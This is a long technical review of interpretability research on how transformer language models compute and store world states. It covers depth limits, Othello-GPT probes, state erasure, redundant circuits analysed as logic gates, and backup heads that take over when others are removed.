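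*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tested large language models, including Gemini, Claude and GPT, on all four levels. They did well on the first two, but on the third and fourth their accuracy fell with length, and it was close to zero on the hardest problems. A lack of depth can't fully explain this drop, because a fixed number of layers is enough for the third level. Transformers that the researchers trained directly on the tasks also failed on longer sequences at the first level, where values never change once set.

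### What feedback changes

Mozer and colleagues trace the depth limit to the layer in which a model computes each state. While a transformer reads the input, information flows only from lower to higher layers. If the model computes the state after one update in layer 5, it can combine that state with the next update only in layer 6 or later. A model that updates step by step therefore computes each new state in a higher layer until it runs out of layers. Running the same layers several times allows more updates, but the number is still limited unless the repetitions also grow with the input, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction.

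Feedback from the top of the network to the bottom removes this limit. Tirosh and colleagues fed the model's output probabilities at each token back into its input at the next. The two-layer model then solved every length up to 16. A second model, which learned from the first one's intermediate states, reached 96% accuracy at 32 updates and 65% at 64, although it had seen at most 16 in training. With feedback, the same few components can do one update at a time, so more updates require running them more times rather than adding components.

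In *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared eight-layer transformers with and without feedback. They trained both kinds on sequences of 32 updates, each of which swapped two of five items or changed nothing, and tested them on sequences of 256. The best model with feedback was right 97% of the time. The ordinary transformer was right less than 1% of the time, which is what we would expect from guessing among the 120 possible orders. On sequences of 64 updates, accuracy fell from 100% with feedback at every update to 20% with feedback at every fourth update.

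The comparison doesn't show that the ordinary transformer failed because it had too few layers. Eight layers are just enough to combine 256 updates if each layer merges them in pairs. The same kind of transformer also did no better than guessing on the parity of 256 bits, which a single layer can compute. It had trained on inputs of at most 40 bits, so it failed there at least partly because it didn't apply what it had learned to longer inputs.

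### Writing down every state

An ordinary transformer can get similar feedback by writing down the state after each update, since everything it writes becomes part of its input. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained a 12-layer model similar to GPT-2 to do this for the 60 even reorderings of five items. The model reads all the updates and then writes the resulting orders one by one. To write the fifth order, it only has to apply the fifth update to the fourth order, which it has just written.

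Zhang, Du and colleagues then patched single heads and MLPs at each step of the answer and found that the circuit hardly changed from one step to the next. It consisted mainly of the first MLP at the token of the current update and the late MLPs at the last token, while patching single heads had little effect. Some heads must still carry the update to the last token, but perhaps several of them do this, so patching one makes little difference.

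Most of the computation that finds the new state happens in the late MLPs. The last MLP produces 72% of the increase in the correct state's logit that comes from these MLPs. Zhang, Du and colleagues matched 90% of the neurons they classified in this MLP to a particular resulting state. Each of these neurons is active mainly when the previous state and the update lead to that neuron's state. With 60 states and 60 updates, there are only 3,600 combinations to learn, however long the sequence is.

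Two further tests support this account. When Zhang, Du and colleagues put errors into the written states but left the most recent one correct, the model still wrote the right next state nearly every time. When they changed the most recent one, accuracy fell to 1.7%. The model therefore relies on the last written state rather than recomputing the state from the full list of updates.

They also trained a model on answers that left out some of the states. At the last token, linear probes could read the next three states, and the later ones were readable only in deeper layers. Each update that the model doesn't write down therefore seems to require additional layers, as in a model that writes down nothing.

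When the model writes down the states, the numbers of layers and components stay constant. The number of nodes is also roughly constant for each written state, but the model has to run the circuit 64 times for 64 updates, so the total number of nodes grows in proportion to the number of updates. Writing down only a few states would not be enough in general. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can still solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> if the number of intermediate tokens it writes is proportional to the logarithm of the input length.

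A constant set of components doesn't guarantee that the model works at any length. Zhang, Du and colleagues trained a version on sequences of up to 20 updates. It wrote the whole series of states correctly 99% of the time for 20 updates, 53% for 23 and 0% for 30. The attention patterns also changed with length, which a list of components wouldn't show. In longer sequences, the model gathered information about the updates at the token that separates them from the answer, and attended to this token while it wrote the answer.

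One likely difficulty is finding the right update in a long input. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) tested a language model trained to simulate programs by writing down each command and the resulting values of all variables. In programs that repeatedly shuffle five variables, its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 commands. Most errors began when the model wrote down the wrong next command rather than the wrong values. When given the right command at each step, it was right 90% of the time after 128 commands. The part that updates the state can therefore remain reliable even when the part that selects the next update fails.

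### Counting heads as the task gets longer

None of these studies measured the smallest circuit for different numbers of updates. The circuits for the box task were identified using texts with few or no updates, and the studies of long sequences tested whole layers, whole models or single steps of a written answer.

The closest thing to such a measurement comes from a task without changing states. Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, studied chains of references, such as "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?", where the model must follow D links to reach the answer. Under simplified assumptions about attention, he proves that this takes at least log<sub>3</sub>(2D) layers, because each layer can at most triple the number of tokens a position has information about. Rounded up, the minimum is 2 layers for 3 links and 5 for 64.

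Muşat trained three transformers, each with 12 layers and one head per layer, on chains with 3 links. He traced their circuits by hand and checked them with ablations. All three used four heads, although three would have been enough. Apart from the first head, the circuits were very different. Training therefore doesn't reliably produce the smallest possible circuit, and a circuit found in one model may not be the only one that works.

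A fourth model, with 24 layers and no MLPs, learned chains with four links and used five heads. During training, two heads appeared first and together followed one link. Each of the next three heads let the model follow one more link, reusing the heads before it. This growth of one head per link is much faster than the lower bound requires. Muşat trained the models to output every item along the chain, which may have encouraged them to add one link at a time. Because the chains had at most four links, we also can't tell whether the growth would slow down in longer chains.

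A similar experiment could measure how circuits grow with state updates. A model with eight layers, one head per layer and one MLP per layer has 16 components, which makes 65,536 possible circuits. This is few enough to test them all on sequences of 4, 8 and 16 updates. For each length, researchers could find the smallest circuit that keeps, say, 95% of the model's accuracy, then remove single positions from it to count its nodes. They would need to use the same kind of ablation at every length and score only the final answer, since otherwise the nodes that produce earlier answers would also count. To separate the effect of more updates from the effect of longer text, they could also train the model on sequences with filler tokens that it should ignore.

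The results should differ clearly between the candidate algorithms. If the model merges pairs, going from 4 updates to 16 should add two layers to the circuit and raise the number of mergers from 3 to 15. If it updates the state one step at a time, eight layers will not be enough for 16 updates. For parity, the circuit could stay the same size. It would be important to repeat the experiment with several training runs, because two models with the same accuracy can learn different algorithms.

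## Is the state computed in one layer or in several?

The number of layers that compute the state varies with the task. A transformer trained on the board game Othello builds up its representation of the board over most of its eight layers, while a small transformer can count open brackets in its first layer. Researchers usually look for the state by training a probe at every layer, and they can often read it from several layers in a row. The residual stream carries a finished result forward, so this doesn't show that several layers compute the state.

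### Building, copying and repeating

Suppose a story moves a key from a drawer to a pocket, and probes find the key's location in a model's vectors from layer 3 onward. This could happen in three ways:

- The model builds the state up. Layer 3 narrows the location down to the drawer or the pocket, and layer 5 settles on the pocket.
- The model copies the state forward. Layer 3 works out the location, and the residual stream carries it to the last layer.
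- The model repeats the update. Layers 3 and 5 each work out the location from the text, and neither needs the other's result.

If the model builds up the state across layer 3 and a later layer, a circuit must include both. If the model computes the state in layer 3 and then copies it forward, the circuit must include only layer 3. If both layers perform the same update, either one is enough, and this is the only case of the three in which the computation is redundant.

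Probe accuracy can reveal building, because it rises from layer to layer, but it doesn't distinguish copying from repeating. To tell those two apart, a researcher can erase the location after layer 3 and check whether it reappears in later layers.

| What a probe finds | Built up | Copied | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 3 | part of the answer | the location | the location |
| After layer 5 | the location | the location | the location |
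| After layer 5, with the location erased after layer 3 | at most part of the answer | nothing | the location |

The erased location could also come back from a leftover copy, so the researcher has to erase it at every token and confirm with a new probe that it is gone. The researcher can also stop the later layers from attending to the earlier text. If the location still comes back, the erasure was incomplete. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) masked the context in this way, from a chosen layer onward, on 15 tasks that each combine two steps. They concluded that language models learn the steps at different depths and carry them out in order. Masking alone would not reveal a repeated update, because the first computation is complete before the mask takes effect.

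Even if the location reappears, layer 5 may not compute it in an ordinary run, since an ablation can change what later components do. The researcher would also have to find the location in what layer 5 adds to the residual stream of the unaltered model.

The permutation task gives a clear example of a state computed over several layers. In the parity-associative models for three items, the probes that Li, Guo and Andreas trained gave the right order a probability of about one third after layer 2, because parity had narrowed the six possible orders to three. Deeper layers narrowed those three to one. The box task showed no sign of this layer-by-layer updating.

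### The board in Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is the best-known test of whether a transformer represents a world state. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc flips the opponent's discs in a line between it and another disc of the same color. One move can therefore change many squares, but the game record lists only the square where the player placed the disc.

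In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on the move lists of 20 million random games. The model never saw a board or the rules, yet its top move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When they left a quarter of all possible games out of the training data, the rate was only 0.02%, so memorizing games can't explain the result.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The table shows the percentage of squares that the probes got wrong. A probe that always predicts "empty" would be wrong on about 47% of squares.

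| After layer | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Nonlinear probe, untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 11.3 | 25.5 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 25.4 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 4.8 | 25.5 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 3.4 | 25.8 |
| 5 | 21.1 | 2.4 | 26.0 |
| 6 | 21.6 | 1.8 | 26.2 |
| 7 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 26.2 |
| 8 | 23.1 | 4.6 | 26.4 |

The nonlinear probe got about seven squares wrong after layer 1 and about one after layer 7. This gradual improvement suggests that the model computes the board over several layers. The error rises again after layer 8, probably because the last layer has to prepare the next-move prediction and no longer needs the whole board.

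The linear probes failed because they classified discs by color. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a linear probe can read the board if it instead classifies each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. These labels switch after every move, as the player about to move alternates between black and white, so a single linear probe for color can't work at every token.

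Li, Hopkins and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the board. They changed the vector at the last move until the nonlinear probe decoded a different disc on one square, then checked whether the model predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board. They made this change in several successive layers, and editing layers 4 to 8 worked best. The average number of wrongly included or missing moves fell from 2.68 to 0.12 on boards that can occur in a real game, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that can't.

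Li, Hopkins and colleagues attribute the need for several edits to attention. An edit in one layer leaves earlier board information unchanged, and later layers can still draw on it through attention. This would explain the need for several edits even if each layer did not compute the board again. In one example, they flipped the disc on C4 after layer 5, but the probe decoded the original color again after layer 6. When they repeated the edit in later layers, the change persisted.

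Layer 6 might have repeated the computation of the disc's color from the list of moves. It might instead have added evidence to a gradual build-up, with that evidence still favoring the old color. Or it might have used information that the edit missed, either at earlier moves or in other directions of the same vector. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the edit changed only the last move's vector and was meant to change a probe's output, not to erase all information about C4.

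### A board made of many local rules

In 2024, researchers examined individual neurons in Othello-GPT and found many narrow rules rather than a general procedure for flipping discs. One neuron in the second layer marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. A neuron in the first layer uses information from three attention heads to suppress this neuron when B4 is empty. The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

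The rule is also unreliable, because it checks whether the squares are occupied but not by whom. When it gives the wrong answer, other rules outweigh it in later layers. The researchers saw this by applying a probe to the model's vectors after each layer. In the first five layers, the probability for a square often rose and fell before it settled. But they had trained the probe on a late layer, so some of the movement may only mean that early layers encode the board differently.

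The layers build up the state together, but some of their computation may be redundant. If two rules in different layers both imply that C4 is the opponent's, either might be enough in a given game, though neither covers all games. The layers' contributions then overlap, and the set of components that matter changes from one position to the next. The researchers couldn't rule out that the model also has a compact general algorithm alongside these rules.

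Othello-GPT has eight layers and would need a separate layer for each board update, so it can't update the board one move at a time over a whole game of up to 60 moves. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) contains a formal proof of this limit. Merging moves in pairs, as in the permutation task, would take only six layers, but it requires a short description of what a block of moves does. This works for permutations because two reorderings combine into a single reordering. A series of Othello moves has no similarly simple summary, because the discs it flips depend on every disc already on the board.

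Later studies support the view that these models represent the board, but they provide less evidence about which parts compute that representation. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found very similar board features in all of them. According to *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025), early layers detect patterns on the board and deeper layers track the changes that moves cause.

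### States that no single layer contains

A model can also represent a state without any one layer containing all of it. The evidence comes from transformers trained on hidden Markov processes, random sources that switch between hidden states and emit a token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the hidden state but can assign a probability to each possibility. These probabilities, called the belief state, are the observer's best summary of the past.

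One such process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts over. It has five hidden states: the start of a group, a first bit of 0, a first bit of 1, a third bit that must be 0, and a third bit that must be 1. In the first three states, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so an observer who knows the hidden state makes the same prediction in all three, even though the first bit helps determine the third.

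When researchers trained a transformer on this process, they could recover the full belief state only by reading several layers together. For another process, with three hidden states, one layer was enough. The difference is probably that the last layer has to keep belief states apart only if they lead to different predictions for the next token. If two belief states lead to the same prediction, the last layer can treat them as one, and the distinction between them remains only in earlier layers.

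When a state is split across layers, different layers hold different parts of it, rather than copying or repeating the same state. In the box task, probes for a complete record of the boxes failed in every layer, but each probe read only one layer at a time, so they could have missed a record split in this way.

### Where information moves in GPT-2 XL

In models trained on ordinary text, patching has also pointed to particular layers, but mostly to ones that move a state rather than compute one. *Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Li, Raman and colleagues, 2025) tested TinyStories, GPT-2 and Pythia models on three tasks. The models had to predict which box an object is in after several moves, which state an abstract machine enters next, and which fruits a customer in a shop can still receive.

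Larger models usually did better, but none did well on hard versions of the tasks. Li, Raman and colleagues report that GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, answered correctly about 70% of the time in the simplest settings. Its accuracy fell below 30% with more than five boxes or more than ten machine states. All the models did worst on the fruit task.

Researchers traced the box task in GPT-2 XL using 100 pairs of texts with three boxes, three objects and two moves. Patching the residual stream at the object's last mention, or at the box it moved to, strongly affected the answer in early layers. The effect faded between layers 20 and 40 of the model's 48, as the information passed to the end of the text. Because the results are averaged over 100 pairs, they don't show whether many layers take part in every text or different layers take part in different texts. The five heads with the largest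 effects attended mainly to the letter of the correct box in the last relevant move, so they appear to retrieve an answer that is already there.

The machine task gave sharper locations. In one example, action M leads from state a to state b, action K leads back to a, and the model must name the state that follows when M is applied again. Information about earlier states often reached the last token at layer 24 in GPT-2 XL and at layer 11 in Pythia-1B. Information about the action didn't reach it, though the next state also depends on the action. The text also names the new state after every action, so a model can answer many questions by finding an earlier occurrence of the same action. Li, Raman and colleagues conclude that the models probably match patterns here rather than track the machine. If so, GPT-2 XL retrieves a state from the text at layer 24, which is closer to copying a state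 than to updating it.

They also conclude that several types of head work together on these tasks, and they recommend path patching as a next step. Patching heads one at a time doesn't show whether those heads divide the work or duplicate it.

### Brackets, parity and three items

Small models trained on a single task make it easier to see what determines how many layers are used to compute the state. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained several kinds of four-layer network on 40-token sequences to track parity, the order of three items, or the number of brackets still open. The table compares transformers with Mamba, a type of network that carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention. A score of 0 means a linear probe does no better than chance, and 1 means it is always right.

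| Task | Network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Parity | Mamba | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Three items | Transformer | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Three items | Mamba | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Open brackets | Transformer | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Open brackets | Mamba | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

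The transformer needs all four layers to compute parity or the order of the items, but only one to count open brackets. The number of open brackets is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, which a model can get by attending evenly to the whole sequence. Parity is harder to read off the resulting average because it changes with every additional 1.

The title of an earlier version of the paper, *Task Structure Reverses Layerwise State Encoding in Sequence Models*, refers to a contrast between the architectures. On parity, the transformer builds up the state gradually, while the other networks mostly finish it in the last layer. On brackets, the transformer finishes after one layer and the others need more layers. The contrast is weak on the three-item task, where Mamba is slightly ahead of the transformer in the middle layers. Jiang used the contrast to predict the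 results for three new tasks, and none of the predictions held for both architectures. The revised paper therefore treats the contrast as an observation and makes no general claim about which tasks need which layers.

Even for one task and one architecture, the layers that compute the state can vary between training runs. Among four transformers trained on parity, the score after layer 3 ranged from 0.27, where the computation had barely started, to 0.95, where it was nearly finished. All four still gave almost perfect answers at the end.

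The training objective also affects which parts of the state a model computes. Jiang trained some transformers to name the type of the innermost open bracket and others to count the open brackets, using the same sequences. After layer 3, a probe for the innermost type was right 96% of the time in the first group and 54% in the second, compared with 50% for guessing. A circuit search on the second group would find no layer that computes the type, because counting the brackets doesn't require it.

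### Erasing a state from a layer

Testing whether later layers repeat an update requires erasing the state first. Jiang found that the usual method, deleting the direction that a linear probe reads, doesn't erase it. When he deleted that direction and trained a new probe on the same layer, the new probe was about as accurate as the first in 58 of 60 cases.

Suppose a vector has two entries that both hold the same bit y, and a probe reads only the first. Setting that entry to zero leaves the vector (0, y), from which a new probe can read the bit just as well. The effect on the model's answer depends on which entry the later computation uses, so the size of any loss in accuracy doesn't show whether the model needs the bit.

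Jiang then trained a probe, deleted its direction, trained another on what was left, and continued until no probe did better than chance or he had deleted 100 of the 128 directions. For parity and the three-item task, deleting one direction had reduced the model's advantage over guessing by at most 4.9%. Deleting the larger set reduced the transformers' advantage by 95% and 97%, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by 0.1% and 4%.

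These two results can't show whether layers repeat the work, because Jiang deleted the directions in the last layer, after which no layer could restore the state. The bracket task is more informative because he deleted directions after the first layer, with three more layers to follow. Deleting 32 of them removed 83% of the transformer's advantage, while deleting random directions removed 4%. The later layers did not recover the count, so the model seems to compute it once and copy it forward. This conclusion is tentative, since the deletion may also have removed information about individual brackets that a later layer would need to recount them.

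Larger models are harder to test in this way. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M and a Mamba model of similar size on parity and brackets. Deleting 256 of the 768 directions reduced the probe to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. He didn't attempt the full erasure at every layer, which a search for repeated updates would require.

Deleting single directions at every layer gives another reason not to equate the most readable layer with the most important one. In Pythia-160M, the number of open brackets was easiest to read after the last of the 12 layers, but deleting the probe's direction did the most damage after the eighth, where it removed 30% of the model's advantage, compared with 19% after the last. In the larger Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, the count was easiest to read after the 23rd layer, but deletion did the most damage after the tenth. The damage varied so much between training runs that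 the exact layers are uncertain. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* also reports a gap between what probes can read and what the model uses, since several facts about open brackets were decodable but played different causal roles.

The small transformer that counts brackets in its first layer duplicates some work within that layer. All four of its heads spread their attention over the sequence in nearly the same way, and the MLP then extracts the count. Jiang infers that the model needs the count the heads jointly produce but doesn't need any particular head.

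## Why does removing one component at a time miss redundant ones?

When a researcher removes one component, the rest of the model keeps running, so the output may not change if another component does the same job. A search that removes components one at a time can therefore discard two heads that do the same essential work, because the model can do without either one as long as it has the other.

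### Two heads that report the same fact

Suppose two attention heads both check whether the apple is in Box F. Each outputs 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't, and an MLP turns the sum x of their outputs into the model's answer:

m(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

Suppose two heads each output 0 or 1, and x is the sum of their outputs. The answer is 0 if x is 0, and 1 if x is 1 or 2, so one head outputting 1 is enough to make the answer 1. In a text where the apple is in Box F, both heads output 1 and the answer is 1. Removing either head alone lowers x to 1 but leaves the answer at 1, so each removal has an effect of 0. Removing both lowers the answer from 1 to 0, the largest effect possible.

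In a corrupted run, the apple is in another box and both heads output 0. Restoring either head's output alone from the original text has the full effect, raising the answer from 0 to 1, even though removing either head alone changes nothing.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Heimersheim and Nanda use the name noising for patching corrupted values into a clean run, and denoising for the reverse. Which of them finds a component depends on how later parts of the model combine its output with that of other components. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish three ways of combining outputs and name them after logic gates:

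- In an AND gate, the later component responds only if all its inputs are present.
- In an OR gate, it responds fully if at least one input is present.
- In an ADDER gate, each input adds its own share to the response.

The two heads above form an OR gate. With m(x) = max(0, x − 1), they would form an AND gate. For an ADDER gate, Chen, Yang and colleagues use m(x) = max(0, x) and let the second head output 1.5. The table shows the answer for each combination of heads.

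| Gate | Both heads | Only head 1 | Only head 2 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Noising starts with both heads present and tests whether removing one causes a drop, so it finds both heads of the AND and ADDER gates but neither head of the OR gate. Denoising starts with both heads removed and tests whether restoring one causes a rise, so it finds both heads of the OR and ADDER gates but neither head of the AND gate. Chen, Yang and colleagues state these results in their paper's first corollary. They assume that the gate feeds directly into the output, because further gates in between make its effect harder to isolate.

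World-state computations can involve both AND and OR gates. In the permutation task, merging two blocks of updates works like an AND gate, since the result is right only if both blocks are. If the corrupted sequence changes every update, restoring one block doesn't help while the other is still wrong, so denoising single nodes would find only the node that does the final merge. Noising single nodes instead misses components of an OR gate, because either one is enough to produce the result. Prakash and colleagues used noising to find the 72 heads in Llama-7B, so two heads that could fully replace each other would both have scored close to zero.

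### Many equally small circuits

By the second corollary, the smallest circuit that is as faithful as possible includes every input of each AND and ADDER gate, but only one input of each OR gate. The smallest circuit that is as complete as possible includes every input of each OR and ADDER gate, but only one input of each AND gate. Chen, Yang and colleagues measure completeness by how badly the model does after they remove the circuit, which is a weaker test than comparing the circuit with the full model under every further removal. A circuit can pass this test even if it can't do the task by itself, because removing one input is enough to break an AND gate.

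The smallest faithful circuit therefore leaves out part of what the model uses, and it isn't unique. In the toy model, either head alone is a perfectly faithful circuit. If a model has k independent pairs like this, a smallest circuit contains one head from each pair, so there are 2<sup>k</sup> such circuits, or 1,024 for ten pairs. If the task also requires 20 heads that have no duplicate, each circuit contains 30 of the 40 heads the model uses, and only those 20 appear in every circuit.

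The search method determines which of these circuits a researcher finds. A greedy search tests edges one at a time and permanently removes each one whose removal barely changes the output. At an OR gate, it removes the branch it tests first and must then keep the other, so the result depends on the order of the search. Methods that learn which edges to keep also end up with one branch, and which one depends on their random starting values. Methods that use gradients estimate each edge's effect with all other edges in place, so they miss both branches.

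Chen, Yang and colleagues compared circuits from repeated runs on the task with Mary and John in GPT-2 small. With learned selection of 1,000-edge circuits, runs differed from each other on about 90 more edges under noising alone than under noising and denoising together. The gap was about 22 edges for greedy search and 5 for gradient estimates. This fits the idea that some of the variation comes from an arbitrary choice between OR branches. But for learned selection, the combined method averages two sets of scores, which could by itself make the results more stable.

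In very small networks, researchers can count the alternative circuits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that do this perfectly. Some may be larger versions of others, because adding a harmless part to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. But they also report that choosing the sparsest circuit doesn't single out one explanation.

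Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small by penalizing a new circuit for reusing edges from an earlier one. On the task with Mary and John, they found two circuits that always preferred the right name. The circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96, though that is about twice the 46 expected from two random sets of the same sizes.

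Removing the first circuit cut the model's accuracy to 46%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, even though nearly 1,200 edges of the second circuit remained. If the two circuits were simply the two branches of an OR gate, those remaining edges should have kept the model working. The search makes such a drop in accuracy more likely because it also rewards circuits whose removal breaks the model.

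Chen, Jin and colleagues attribute the many circuits to addition. When thousands of edges each contribute a little, many different selections of edges add up to almost the same total, and the small differences don't change the answer if the right name has a large enough lead. So even an ADDER gate can have several smallest circuits if the measure is accuracy. For example, if three heads each add 1 to a score that must reach 1.5, any two of them are enough.

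Researchers disagree about how much differences between circuits matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes circuits in Pythia models that differ in structure but are interchangeable. The alternative circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not interchangeable, so two circuits with the same score may still work differently.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Redundant causes are an old problem in the philosophy of causation, as Mueller (2024) explains in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. In 1973, David Lewis proposed that one event causally depends on a second if it would happen with the second but not without it. Removing a component from a model tests for this kind of dependence.

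Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would shatter it. The bottle would still break if only one of them threw, so by Lewis's test its breaking depends on neither throw, even though the two rocks shattered it. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and the two heads in the toy model are an example.

In preemption, by contrast, Suzy's rock hits the bottle first, so Billy's rock does nothing, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed. Backup heads are like Billy's rock because they contribute little until another head is removed. Mueller writes that removing components one at a time would find the first cause but miss the backup. This holds if the backup makes up for only part of the loss, but one that makes up for all of it would hide the first cause as well.

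Preemption is easier to detect than overdetermination, because a researcher can remove the components already found and search again. For example, a second search would find the spare copy that the small Gemma model studied by Gur-Arieh and colleagues uses when it can't attend to the key word. With overdetermination, the first search may not find any components to remove.

In 2024, Mueller noted that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Mueller expected most components' contributions to add together, which would make each one detectable. Chen, Yang and colleagues later found possible cases of overdetermination in the much smaller GPT-2 small. They labeled an edge OR if only denoising found it, AND if only noising found it, and ADDER if both did. Removing one OR edge had little effect on the output, and the inputs of an OR gate nearly always came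 from heads with the same function.

But these labels depend on how many edges each search keeps. If denoising keeps many more edges than noising, some ADDER edges are mislabeled as OR. Chen, Yang and colleagues kept the same number of edges in both searches, which reduces the problem but doesn't guarantee correct labels. They also found that ADDER gates contribute much more to the output than the other two kinds, as one would expect from Mueller's view.

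### Searching over sets of components

In principle, researchers can find redundant components by removing them in sets. Removing both components is enough in the toy model, but if an OR gate had three branches, removing any one or two of them wouldn't change the output. Mueller concludes that testing all possible combinations isn't feasible, even with fast approximations. The 1,024 heads in Llama-7B form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million groups of three. At one test per second, testing the pairs would take six days, and testing the groups of three would take more than five years.

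The number of combinations is much larger if the search has to distinguish token positions. For a text with seven boxes, there are about 1.5 billion ways to choose two heads, each at a particular token.

Mueller recommends combining noising and denoising instead, as do Chen, Yang and colleagues. This finds simple OR gates with only twice as many tests, but it can miss other kinds of redundancy. Chen, Jin and colleagues identified three such edges in GPT-2 small. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%, and removing the third made almost no further difference. Removing one edge from the full model therefore doesn't reveal them, and neither does restoring one when all three are missing. The edges form a chain from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output, so they aren't three copies of the same connection.

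*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proposes a more systematic search for blocking sets, which are sets of components whose removal breaks the model's behavior. A faithful circuit must contain at least one component from every blocking set, and the smallest collection that does so is the smallest circuit. In the toy OR gate, the only blocking set is the pair of heads, so the circuit needs just one of them. In the AND gate, each head is a blocking set by itself, so the circuit needs both. The blocking sets are therefore more informative than the smallest circuit, because they include both heads of the OR gate.

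Choosing the smallest collection is an NP-complete problem, so no known method is fast in every case, although modern solvers can often solve it in practice. Finding all the blocking sets also takes a lot of computation. Hadad and colleagues experimented on small image-recognition networks and searched only for sets of up to three components.

Their result also requires that adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. This doesn't hold for accuracy on the box task, where 175 of Llama-7B's heads did better than the whole model. If two components cancel each other out, removing either one can change the answer even though removing both has no effect. A search that removes one component at a time would then keep both, and the circuit would be too large.

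A researcher with a short list of candidates can test every subset of them. Yavuz (2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 MLP neurons in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, using questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Replacing the neurons' values with those from a question about the main character changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". In Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, four of the 12 neurons were enough.

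Across three models, replacing all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, at least two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. The neurons' effects mostly added up, so separate subsets could each be enough when the right answer had only a small lead. In an OR gate, by contrast, changing one branch would leave the answer the same. Yavuz found such subsets in 13 of 15 cases with a small lead and 4 of 13 with a larger one, but chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results. Yavuz also chose the 12 neurons by their measured or estimated individual effects, so even this exhaustive search could miss neurons that matter only in combination.

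## Do other components take over when part of a circuit is removed?

In some tasks, they do. In the sentence about Mary and John, GPT-2 small uses three attention heads to copy the right name to the output. Removing all three shrinks the model's preference for "Mary" by only about a tenth, because other heads then contribute more. Researchers call this partial recovery self-repair.

### Name movers and their backups

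According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small finds the right name in three steps. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others keep the name movers, the last heads in the chain, from attending to "John". The name movers then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues also found negative name movers, which lower the score of the right name, and backup name movers, which start to copy it when the regular name movers are missing.

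Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the backup heads compensate when the name movers are removed. On their sentences, the logit of the right name was 2.57 higher than that of the wrong one. Removing the three name movers lowered this margin by only 0.28, to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

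Gong and colleagues tested whether the backups cause the recovery by removing the name movers and freezing each backup at its output from the intact model. The margin was then 0.57 lower than when the backups could respond. The backups' direct contribution had risen by 1.11 when they could respond, about twice as much, so other parts of the model probably compensated in turn for the frozen backups.

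### From the Hydra effect to copy suppression

Self-repair also occurs with other text. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers of a larger language model while it completed factual statements, and found that later layers made up for part of the loss. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that regrows severed heads.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained part of the recovery in GPT-2 small. Head 7 of layer 10 lowers the logit of a word that the model is about to repeat from earlier text. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. The head attends to the first "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely.

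In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers promote "Mary", so this head suppresses "Mary". Without the name movers, the head has less to suppress, so it pushes "Mary" down less. This head and head 10 of layer 11, which works the same way, account for 39% of the total increase in the later heads' direct contributions, but only because they suppress the right answer less.

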